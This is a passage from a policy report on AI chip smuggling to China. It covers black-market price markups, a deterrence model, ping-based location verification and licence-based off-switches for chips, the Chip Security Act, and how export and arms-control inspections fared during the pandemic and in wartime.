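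The suspicion about missing chips comes from a press count that Epoch AI quotes. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or somewhere Nvidia did not look. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The need for a census so long after the inspection means that a visit by two governments had not publicly accounted for chips worth an estimated $1.7 billion.

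Confirmed quantities of smuggled chips are far smaller than alleged ones. For instance, a plea deal in a case involving a firm called Hao Global supports the view that 1,776 H100s reached China. The large estimates could still be right, since courts work slowly and prosecutors pursue what they can prove. But those estimates rest mostly on claims that no court has tested.

### When does smuggling pay?

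A simple model makes the incentives clearer. It is illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions. Suppose a smuggler buys a cargo of chips for 1 unit of money and can sell it in China for 1 + m, where m is the markup. The authorities catch the shipment with probability p. The smuggler then loses the cargo and also pays a penalty f, measured as a share of the cargo's purchase value. The expected profit is:

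(1 − p) × m − p × (1 + f) = m − p × (1 + m + f)

Smuggling becomes unprofitable when the share of shipments caught, p, exceeds m / (1 + m + f), where m is the markup and f is the penalty, both as fractions of the cargo's value. If the penalty equals the value of the cargo (f = 1), the threshold is 0.2 / 2.2, or about 9 per cent, at a markup of 20 per cent, and 0.6 / 2.6, or about 23 per cent, at a markup of 60 per cent. A shortage that tripled the markup from 20 to 60 per cent would therefore force the authorities to catch about two and a half times as large a share of shipments to deter smuggling as effectively.

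Heavier penalties lower the threshold. CNAS calculated that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have drawn penalties of more than $200 million. Two of the orders it describes were worth $103 million and $120 million, which suggests an f of roughly 2. At that level, the thresholds fall to 6 and 17 per cent. The model also leaves out prison sentences, which can reach 20 years for conspiracy to violate export controls. However, the authorities have little money to catch smugglers. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, compared with an annual BIS enforcement budget of $55 million.

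The model is probably too optimistic in assuming that authorities seize the cargo whenever they catch a smuggler. In the servers case, prosecutors say the real machines had already left for China when auditors looked at the decoys. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct earlier shipments, but they can't get the chips back. If the smuggler keeps the proceeds and pays a fine later, expected profit becomes m − p × f, and smuggling stops being profitable when p exceeds m / f. With f = 1 and a markup of 60 per cent, authorities would have to catch 60 per cent of shipments instead of 23 per cent. Once the markup is larger than the penalty, even catching every shipment would not deter smuggling unless courts also confiscate the proceeds or send people to prison.

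A shortage does not necessarily raise m. Suppose a server costs $500,000 and sells on the black market for $600,000, and then a shortage doubles both prices, to $1 million and $1.2 million. The markup is still 20 per cent and the threshold still 9 per cent. The profit on each server has doubled, but so has the loss if the authorities seize it. Deterrence would weaken only if penalties were fixed in dollars and so shrank relative to the cargo's value.

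This argument is more complicated when manufacturers hold their prices below what buyers would pay, as memory makers do under some long-term contracts. A favoured customer could then resell chips into China at a large profit, but could make most of that profit by reselling to a permitted buyer, with no risk of prison. The incentive to smuggle therefore depends on the gap between the Chinese price and the best legal resale price. Measuring the markup from the manufacturer's list price can overstate that incentive.

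### Black-market prices since 2024

In 2024 the markup on smuggled chips varied widely between deals. Epoch AI lists one broker's chips at about $50 million in manufacturers' prices and $103 million on resale, a markup of 106 per cent. Another broker's chips were listed at $180 million and resold for $230 million, a markup of 28 per cent. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that smuggled supply was not especially tight.

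Better figures exist for a later product, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. *Nvidia's Forbidden Fruit*, Benzinga's summary of Reuters reporting from April 2026, gives Chinese and American prices for that month and for late 2025. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* relays Financial Times prices from June. In late November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

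| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Markup | Share of shipments to catch (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | About $500,000 | 14% | 7% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | About $550,000 | 82% | 29% |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 | 175% | 47% |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | A fifth to a sixth of the Chinese price | 400–500% | 67–71% |

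The last two rows probably overstate the markup. The June figure uses a lower American price than Reuters gave in April. With the Reuters price, the markup would be 100 per cent and the threshold 33 per cent. The November figure is the top of a range of asking prices. A week later, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reported a price of $3 million, but also that Shenzhen dealers had no B300 servers left to sell. Few buyers may have paid such prices.

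Even so, the gap clearly widened, and the timing suggests that the worldwide shortage was not the main cause. The shortage was already severe in late 2025, when the markup on a B300 server was only 14 per cent. Over the next few months, the American price rose by about 10 per cent and the Chinese price by about 75 per cent. A general shortage should have raised the two prices more evenly.

People in the trade gave more local explanations. Sources in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* said that prices had been climbing since early in the year because of strong Chinese demand, but rose sharply once the crackdown on smuggling reduced black-market supply. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* also attributes the increase to a Chinese customs freeze on chips that the United States had approved for sale.

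By the autumn, chips were getting slightly easier to find in the United States and harder to find in China. 方 reported that the hourly price of renting a B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November. In China, rental prices rose by nearly 10 per cent from the middle of November, after the new BIS rule restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

The price of smuggled chips can rise whether smuggling is growing or shrinking. Growing demand raises both the price and the number of chips smuggled, while shutting down smugglers raises the price but reduces the number. Empty stockrooms in Shenzhen fit the second explanation better, and Epoch AI suggested in April that the disruption of several large operations might reduce the flow. But its estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they cannot confirm that this happened.

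The markup may reflect successful enforcement. If smugglers compete until they only break even, the last column of the table shows the risk they believe they face, which rose from 7 per cent to about two-thirds within a year. But enforcement probably explains only part of the markup, because middlemen take a share and anyone with scarce stock can charge what desperate buyers will pay. High markups also attract new smugglers, so the crackdown would have to continue for years to keep volumes down.

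The best evidence that scarcity can increase the volume of smuggling comes from 2025, when US export controls caused the scarcity. In April, the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls and that Chinese companies were buying legally in large numbers. More than $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips then reached China illegally in about three months, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. The $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro indictment were allegedly smuggled in the same period. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted the restriction in July.

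This evidence is confounded by the arrival of Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips at about the same time, which Chinese buyers would have wanted anyway. But it fits the broader trend. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, and attributes part of the rise to tighter controls. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, because smugglers were switching to more powerful ones.

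### Smuggling during a worldwide shock

A worldwide supply shock would hurt smugglers as well as help them. They need new chips to divert, and during a shortage manufacturers ration their output and favour customers they know. A front company with no history would struggle to place a large order, particularly if suppliers visited their customers' building sites, as TSMC has started to do. An established cloud company could order more easily, which is one reason allegations against firms such as Megaspeed matter more than those against small brokers.

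The price gap would widen if the shock cut supply in China more than elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, but this figure comes from a model of whole economies and is weak evidence about AI chips in particular. But Chinese buyers can partly substitute domestic chips. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards them. Smuggled servers become less valuable as Chinese chips improve and Chinese factories can make more of them.

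If new chips stopped arriving, smugglers would have to obtain chips that are in use. Old hardware is already valuable enough to smuggle. By June 2026, servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips sold in China for as much as 600,000 yuan (about $82,000), roughly three times their price in late 2025. Owners outside China bought such servers years ago, some before controls on AI chips existed, and a licensing office that concentrates on new sales has little reason to know where they are.

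## Could chips still be located remotely in a crisis?

Location verification is any method of confirming where a chip is after its sale. The leading method is ping-based location verification, in which trusted servers time a chip's signed replies to calculate how far away it can be. This method would remain useful on damaged or congested networks, because delays can make a correctly located chip look suspicious but cannot make a smuggled chip appear to be in the right place. The bigger problems in a crisis would be that few installed chips have the feature and that owners can stop their chips from replying.

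### How a ping limits a chip's distance

Ping-based verification needs landmark servers, which are trusted machines at known locations. It also needs chips that hold a private cryptographic key their owners cannot extract. Each check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature.
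3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's public key. A valid signature proves that this particular chip replied, and that it did so after the challenge reached it.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre move at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so 100 km is more realistic. A cautious regulator would still use 150 km, because a smuggler might send part of the signal by radio, which is faster than fibre.

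GPS would not work because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Locating a chip by timing its reply also keeps the data on it private.

Suppose a chip's export terms place it in southern Malaysia, halfway between landmarks in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, which are about 300 km apart. Each landmark gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, so the chip is within 300 km of both. Circles of that radius around the landmarks overlap in a lens 300 km wide and about 520 km long. If the regulator assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, the radius shrinks to 200 km and the lens to about 100 by 265 km. A third landmark, away from the line between the first two, could trim the ends of the lens.

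These two landmarks could easily prove that the chip was not in China, but not that it was in Malaysia, because the larger lens includes part of Indonesia. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so any reply that reached Singapore within 13 milliseconds would rule out China (2,000 ÷ 150 ≈ 13.3). American lawmakers mostly want this kind of answer. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to" (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

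Greater precision is hard to get. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, the Georgetown think tank, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A ping also cannot identify the person using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. This objection is sound, but it applies to every method of checking location, including a site visit.

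### Late replies and silent chips

Delays can cause false alarms but not false clearances, because congestion, a detour or deliberate stalling can only make a reply later, which enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. A smuggler could put a machine in Malaysia to answer the pings, but without the chip's key the machine would have to forward each challenge to China and wait for the signature, and the extra journey would show up in the timing.

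This holds only if the key stays inside the chip and the landmarks can be trusted. Someone who copied the key could sign replies in Malaysia for a chip in China. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced attackers could fake an approved location.

The server can overcome most congestion by sending many pings and keeping the fastest reply. If congestion delayed 90 per cent of pings at random, the chance of all 100 pings being delayed would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. But real congestion comes in spells, so the server would need to spread its pings over hours or days.

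A cut cable is harder to deal with, since every signal must take a longer route until a ship repairs the break. How much the delay matters depends on the distance to China. The reply from the Malaysian chip could take 11 milliseconds longer than usual and still rule out Hainan. A landmark in Taipei would have almost no margin, because the Chinese mainland is less than 200 km away and a reply would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond to rule it out.

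Chips that do not reply at all create more work, and in a crisis their silence is much weaker evidence of smuggling. Suppose a regulator monitors a million chips, and smugglers have diverted and disconnected 1,000 of them. If a crisis silenced 1 per cent of the honest chips, the regulator would have about 10,000 false alerts, and only about 1 alert in 11 would point to a smuggled chip. In a quiet month, when perhaps 0.01 per cent of honest chips fell silent, it would have about 100 false alerts, and about 10 alerts in 11 would point to a smuggled chip.

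Chips that stopped responding would be clustered. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which could all be in one data centre that has lost its connection. The regulator might then be able to explain every alert with a single phone call. It would therefore do better to investigate sites than individual chips, starting with sites where only some of the chips stopped responding.

An owner could also use an outage to move chips undetected. The regulator would learn most when the connection returned. Chips that responded from their old site would probably never have left, and inspectors should visit the rest if they could travel. Waiting until then would do some harm, but a limited amount. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) equates an estimated 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers. By that measure, 10,000 chips would make up 2 to 4 per cent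 of one such machine.

### What does CSET recommend?

CSET compared methods of location verification on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Pings and physical inspections did best. CSET judged pings more robust than inventory software, mail-in inspections, video inspections and other ways of locating a chip remotely. Pings also cost less than physical inspections in the long run, because they are easier to scale to more chips.

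The think tank CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial" and the benefits as useful but limited. A ping system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But CSET also stresses that significant shortcomings limit the net value of location verification and have received too little attention. It recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up the leads. In a crisis, both parts could fail at once, because false alerts would multiply just as inspectors became unable to travel.

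CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first, rather than require pings immediately. After a trial period, BIS could make the best methods compulsory. One body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. CSET wants a BIS-certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia, for instance, would have a conflict if it had to report its own customers.

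An independent operator might also help in a crisis, because a data centre in a country that had fallen out with the United States might keep answering a neutral body's pings after it had stopped answering an American agency's. But BIS certification would make the operator look less neutral, and a single operator would be an obvious target for hackers.

The largest system that companies actually use is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring tool that the chip designer Nvidia announced in December 2025. It uses data from servers and the delay in their communications to assess whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It gave no start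 date and did not say what would happen to a company that declined.

### What could a crisis break?

Damage to submarine cables would do less harm if landmarks and chips were on the same side of the break. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur can measure a Malaysian chip's response time over land lines even when the country has lost most of its international connections. Only the result has to go abroad, and a signed record can be sent by satellite or a few days later. A system with landmarks in every country that has many AI chips would therefore withstand cable damage much better than one with a few regional hubs.

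Landmark servers in or near a war zone could lose power or be attacked. Losing one usually makes a chip's location less precise, but the remaining servers may still be able to rule out China. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a delay-based system designed to withstand false measurements from some of its participants. In a baseline test, the system located machines to within 100 km over a large fraction of the area.

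A captured landmark would be more dangerous than a destroyed one, because whoever controlled it could report falsely short response times and so clear chips that were somewhere else. The operator could guard against this by requiring several separately controlled landmarks to agree before clearing a chip, but it would then need more working servers at a time when it had fewer.

Software is another weak point. Some chips would need new firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, before they could answer pings properly. Owners would have to install it, and if their data centres are under strain, they may put off any update that risks taking machines offline. If hackers found a flaw during the crisis, the fix would have to reach owners over the same damaged networks, and they might not want it.

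Many older chips are outside any such system. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100. But H100 owners would still need a product to install, and Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports attestation, the signed self-reporting on which Fleet Intelligence relies, only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The A100s that smugglers were reselling in 2026 are even older than the H100.

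Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips in November 2026. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diversion, had imported at least 136,000 by late 2025. Coverage will grow mainly as factories ship new chips, so a halt in production would slow that growth.

Owners can also refuse to reply. Nvidia has strong leverage over them while new chips are scarce and they want more. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Nvidia partner with customers in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips. If a war stopped production, Nvidia would have no new chips to withhold. It could still deny repairs and software updates, but that is a weaker threat to an owner whose machines work.

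Military users, banks and hospitals might disconnect their data centres from outside networks to protect them from attack, and a remote observer could not distinguish this from an attempt to hide diverted chips. Inspectors would have to check such sites in person.

### Chips that stop without permission

A ping cannot stop a smuggled chip from working. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that regulators might one day combine location checks with the power to lock or slow down chips remotely. But a smuggler can disconnect a chip and shield it from radio signals, so the command may never reach it.

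*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes the opposite arrangement, in which a chip stops working unless it keeps receiving permission. Thousands of small security circuits on the chip would each control an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs the number to create a licence, and the circuit checks the signature before adding to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and the circuit blocks the operation when the allowance reaches zero.

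Each of these circuits needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use only about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion. A smuggler would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. However, the design is for future chips, and Ansari classes on-chip metering, including Petrie's version, as still needing research and development.

The chip needs no live connection while its allowance lasts. For a network failure, Petrie suggests licences that are valid for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. The data in each direction would fit on a memory stick. With 1,000 circuits per chip, a data centre of 100,000 chips would send out 100 million random numbers of 16 bytes each, or 1.6 gigabytes. The licences would total 6.4 gigabytes at 64 bytes per signature, a common size.

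The timing of renewals is a harder problem. If licences last seven days, owners renew them only when they expire, and expiry dates are spread evenly, a three-day failure of the licensing service would stop three-sevenths of the chips, or about 430,000 in every million. With 30-day licences, it would stop 10 per cent. Owners could avoid the problem by renewing every day, so that a seven-day licence always had at least six days left. But longer licences would also let a stolen chip keep working for longer after the authoriser stopped renewing its licence.

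Power cuts would be worse, because the allowance in Petrie's main design returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A data centre that had just received a week's permission would need new licences after a brief blackout. It could not store spare ones, since each licence works only with a random number that the circuit has just generated. Petrie also describes circuits that use a counter instead of random numbers. An authoriser could in principle predict the counter's values and sign emergency licences in advance, but anyone holding them could run the chips without further approval.

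If ping-based verification fails, every chip keeps working, but officials lose track of some of them. With expiring licences, a failure instead cuts off legitimate users, perhaps including hospitals and emergency services, from their computers in the middle of the crisis. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys used to sign licences, the chips would never work again. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places and requiring several independent parties to approve each licence so that a thief could not issue licences alone. In a war, bringing those parties together could cause delays.

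The authoriser might also withhold licences on purpose. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could build deliberate flaws into a licensing mechanism and use them to restrict another bloc's chips. Nvidia rejects the idea of such controls, and said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A foreign government would have another reason to object, because every chip in the country would depend on another state's permission.

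Even so, Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the bill closest to passing, is much milder. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced it in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original version required security mechanisms on high-performance AI chips before export and made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

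The House committee's March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of diversion, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. The bill also cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area, according to *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill. The group adds that the option of on-site audits protects data centres with no outside connection.

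Rehman finds that most of the deadlines are twice as long as in the original bill. The last column of the table applies if the bill becomes law in December 2026 without further changes.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting failures and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
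| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if judged appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The Commerce Department could act sooner, since these are maximum periods. As written, the duty covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it seems to leave out a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner. A separate clause would let the department keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but would not require it to. Without such a record, officials might know that a chip had responded from Malaysia but not whether it was supposed to be there.

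The reporting duty could cause trouble in a crisis. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it, and BIS would decide what counts as reasonable. During a long cable failure, a two-day limit would overwhelm BIS staff with reports about chips that had not been diverted, but a two-month limit would give smugglers two months before a company had to report. A sensible rule might set a short period for normal times and a longer one for regions with a confirmed outage.

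The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Foster, who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

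Foster is an interested party and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but the demonstration on H100s and Nvidia's own tool are strong evidence that basic location checks are feasible. However, Fleet Intelligence has so far covered only customers who chose to use it, and no published trial has shown how a large system would perform against owners trying to deceive it or during a regional network failure.

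The Chip Security Act would not guarantee that chips could be located remotely, because the Commerce Department could meet its duty under the law with either location tracking or inventory monitoring. According to Faisal, Senator Tim Scott's endorsement on 3 December 2026 was the last approval House and Senate leaders needed to attach the Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Bloomberg reported that the full text could appear within days. Congress still has to pass the package.

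## Could inspectors still reach the chips?

When a chip stops responding to remote checks, somebody has to look for it in person. During the pandemic, American export officials still made about 1,000 visits a year worldwide, but China let them make none on the mainland for more than two years. Similarly, governments that no longer wanted arms inspectors hindered them more than closed airports or even shelling did.

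### What a visit can establish

An end-use check is a visit by officials to confirm that an exported item is where, and used as, its terms require. BIS makes some of these visits before a shipment, to confirm that the buyer is genuine, but most are post-shipment verifications of goods already delivered. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts to Combat* (2026) describes how the work is divided. Specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, and export control officers then visit the buyers. Each check ends in one of three ratings:

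- Favourable: the buyer is using the item as the licence and the regulations require.
- Unfavourable: the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion.
- Unverified: the officer could not finish the check, for instance because the buyer refused to cooperate or nobody could find the goods.

BIS should put buyers with either of the two bad ratings on a watch list, and an unfavourable rating should also lead to an investigation.

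At a data centre, an officer can count the servers, compare their serial numbers with the export paperwork and ask the operator to display each chip's electronic identity. These checks can establish that the chips were in the building that day, but not who was renting them or where they will be next month. A server's label also proves little about what is inside, as the decoy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly showed.

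The officer can open a random sample of the servers instead of every one. If a fraction d of the servers are decoys and the officer opens n of them, the chance of finding at least one decoy is 1 − (1 − d)^n. For a 95 per cent chance, the officer must open 29 servers if one in ten is a decoy, and about 300 if one in a hundred is. A visit is therefore much more likely to expose a sham data centre than to catch an owner who has sold a few machines. The owner must not have time to prepare, which is why Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act's option of "periodic" audits does not require random or short-notice visits.

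### The pandemic and the closed door in China

The figures below cover all items that BIS controls, not just chips. Fiscal 2020 began in October 2019, so it includes about five months before the pandemic closed borders.

| Fiscal year | Checks completed worldwide | Countries | Post-shipment checks selected in China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 1,000 | 50 | – |
| 2020 | 987 | 37 | 84 |
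| 2021 | 1,030 | 49 | 84 |
| 2022 | 1,151 | 54 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,509 | 62 | 238 |
| 2024 | – | – | 174 |
| 2025 | 1,840 | 73 | – |

The 2018 figures come from Visual Compliance, which sells export-compliance software. Those for 2020 and 2021 come from two summaries by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Enforcement Measures on the Rise* and *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*. The later worldwide totals come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2022 Annual Report*, *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023* and *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. The last column comes from the Inspector General's audit.

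The worldwide total hardly fell in 2020, but officers reached a quarter fewer countries than in 2018. By the end of fiscal 2021, they were reaching nearly as many countries as in 2018.

In China, by contrast, the government had not allowed a single check for over two years before October 2022, according to Kevin Kurland, a BIS official cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The 84 checks listed for 2021 and the 62 for 2022 must therefore have been mostly in Hong Kong, or else checks that BIS had selected but could not yet carry out. The law firm's summaries probably confuse where BIS's officers were based with where they went. They put about three-quarters of all checks in 2020 and 2021 in China and six other places, which seems to contradict Kurland, but those are the places where BIS posts its officers.

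BIS used remote reviews of American exporters' filings as a partial substitute for some domestic visits. It conducted one in fiscal 2020, 65 in 2021, 34 in 2022 and seven in 2023, when travel was normal again. These reviews catch errors in export paperwork, but they can't replace visits to foreign buyers because a competent smuggler would file error-free forms.

Inspectors regained access to mainland China after BIS changed its policy in October 2022. Under the new policy, BIS puts a company on the Unverified List, a public warning to exporters, if the company's government keeps delaying a check. If the delay continues for another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List and largely cut it off from American goods. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China over the following year and cleared its backlog.

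Officials have given two explanations for the change. Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement, dated the better cooperation to the end of China's lockdowns, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). But his superior, Alan Estevez, had already noticed a "change in attitude" at China's commerce ministry in early December 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022). China was only then abandoning its strictest pandemic rules, so the threat of the Entity List probably mattered more than the end of the lockdowns. That threat would weaken if chip production stopped, as would Nvidia's leverage over its customers.

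### A few officers and many unread files

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had officers at seven embassies and consulates, in Beijing, Dubai, Frankfurt, Hong Kong, Istanbul, New Delhi and Singapore, each covering a region. These officers made about 79 per cent of that year's checks, or roughly 170 per post. Special agents and analysts sent from the United States, and commercial officers at other embassies, did the rest. BIS does not give a head count, but as an indication of scale, its *Fiscal Year 2022 President's Budget Submission* (2021) requested only about $4.8 million for defence-related enforcement overseas. By fiscal 2025 posted officers made about 88 per cent of checks. BIS therefore now relies more on people already in the region, which helps when flights stop, unless the region itself is at war.

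BIS can also move people quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it sent temporary officers to Finland, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Taiwan to look for goods on their way to Russia. These officers made about 160 checks in fiscal 2022, 14 per cent of the total. None of the five countries was at war. This is probably the most realistic form of wartime inspection, with officers working in the countries that diverted goods would pass through and not in the war zone.

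The audit found a more ordinary weakness, which is that 99 of the 642 post-shipment checks BIS selected in China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024 were still open in its case system. This is more worrying than the low rate of checks, about one for every 14,600 exports, because most of those exports were harmless goods that nobody needed to check. Nobody had carried out 23 of the open checks, which covered items worth $1.75 million. Officers had made the visits for most of the other 76, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor, although BIS guidance gives them five or ten days to do so. Half of the 76 had waited more than a year. As a result, BIS left 13 buyers with bad results off its watch list and failed to open five investigations.

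BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the case system cannot send reminders and supervisors have to look up each check by hand. If a crisis doubled the number of suspicious sites, BIS could get its officers into them and still fail to act on what they found.

### A pause that became permanent

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a much stronger inspection system. It limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and required each to keep the other informed of where even its undeployed missiles were. It also provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and data exchanges twice a year (Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*).

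The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* describes how they extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired, but did not resume inspections. By the summer of 2022 the pandemic no longer justified the pause, but Russia barred inspections on the ground that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling to the United States. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* confirms that inspections never restarted.

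New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect the main limits for another year, but the United States let the deadline pass without responding (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The offer did not include verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). By then, inspections had been suspended for almost six of the treaty's fifteen years, and each country had missed the chance to carry out about 100 inspections.

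Both countries still had satellites, which can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Inspectors used to settle such questions by checking in person. Satellites can likewise find a data centre and estimate its power supply, but they can't count the chips inside.

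Both sides accepted the pandemic as a reason to pause New START inspections. Restarting them required a new agreement, and by the time travel was safe, the two governments were on opposite sides of a war. An inspection agreement for chips could avoid this problem by setting a date on which visits resume unless both sides agree to extend the pause, though a government determined to keep inspectors out could still ignore the date.

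### The inspectors who kept working

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, faced the same closed borders in March 2020 and kept inspecting. When airlines stopped flying, the agency chartered aircraft for its inspectors for the first time. Inspectors quarantined and made longer trips, though regional offices in Tokyo and Toronto shortened some journeys. The agency postponed less urgent work to prioritize inspections that could not wait.

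The IAEA also had equipment in place. It puts tamper-evident seals on containers of nuclear material and cameras in the rooms around them, so inspectors who arrive late can still tell whether anybody touched the material while they were away. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". BIS has nothing comparable, so its officers know only what they see in a data centre on the day they visit.

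Money and aircraft explain only part of the contrast with New START. Countries under IAEA safeguards must give the agency access whether or not their rivals do, so there were no reciprocal visits for two governments to suspend. Most also wanted the inspections, because a clean report helps a country buy nuclear fuel and reassures its neighbours.

### Inspection in wartime

The IAEA has also worked at a nuclear plant on a front line, the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, which Russian troops seized in March 2022. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, led a team there that September. Some of its members stayed, and the agency then kept a small rotating team at the plant. Replacements had to cross the front line. In December 2024 a drone badly damaged one of the agency's vehicles on the way, and fighting delayed a rotation in early 2025. The agency's staff have not always been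 able to see every part of the plant they asked to see.

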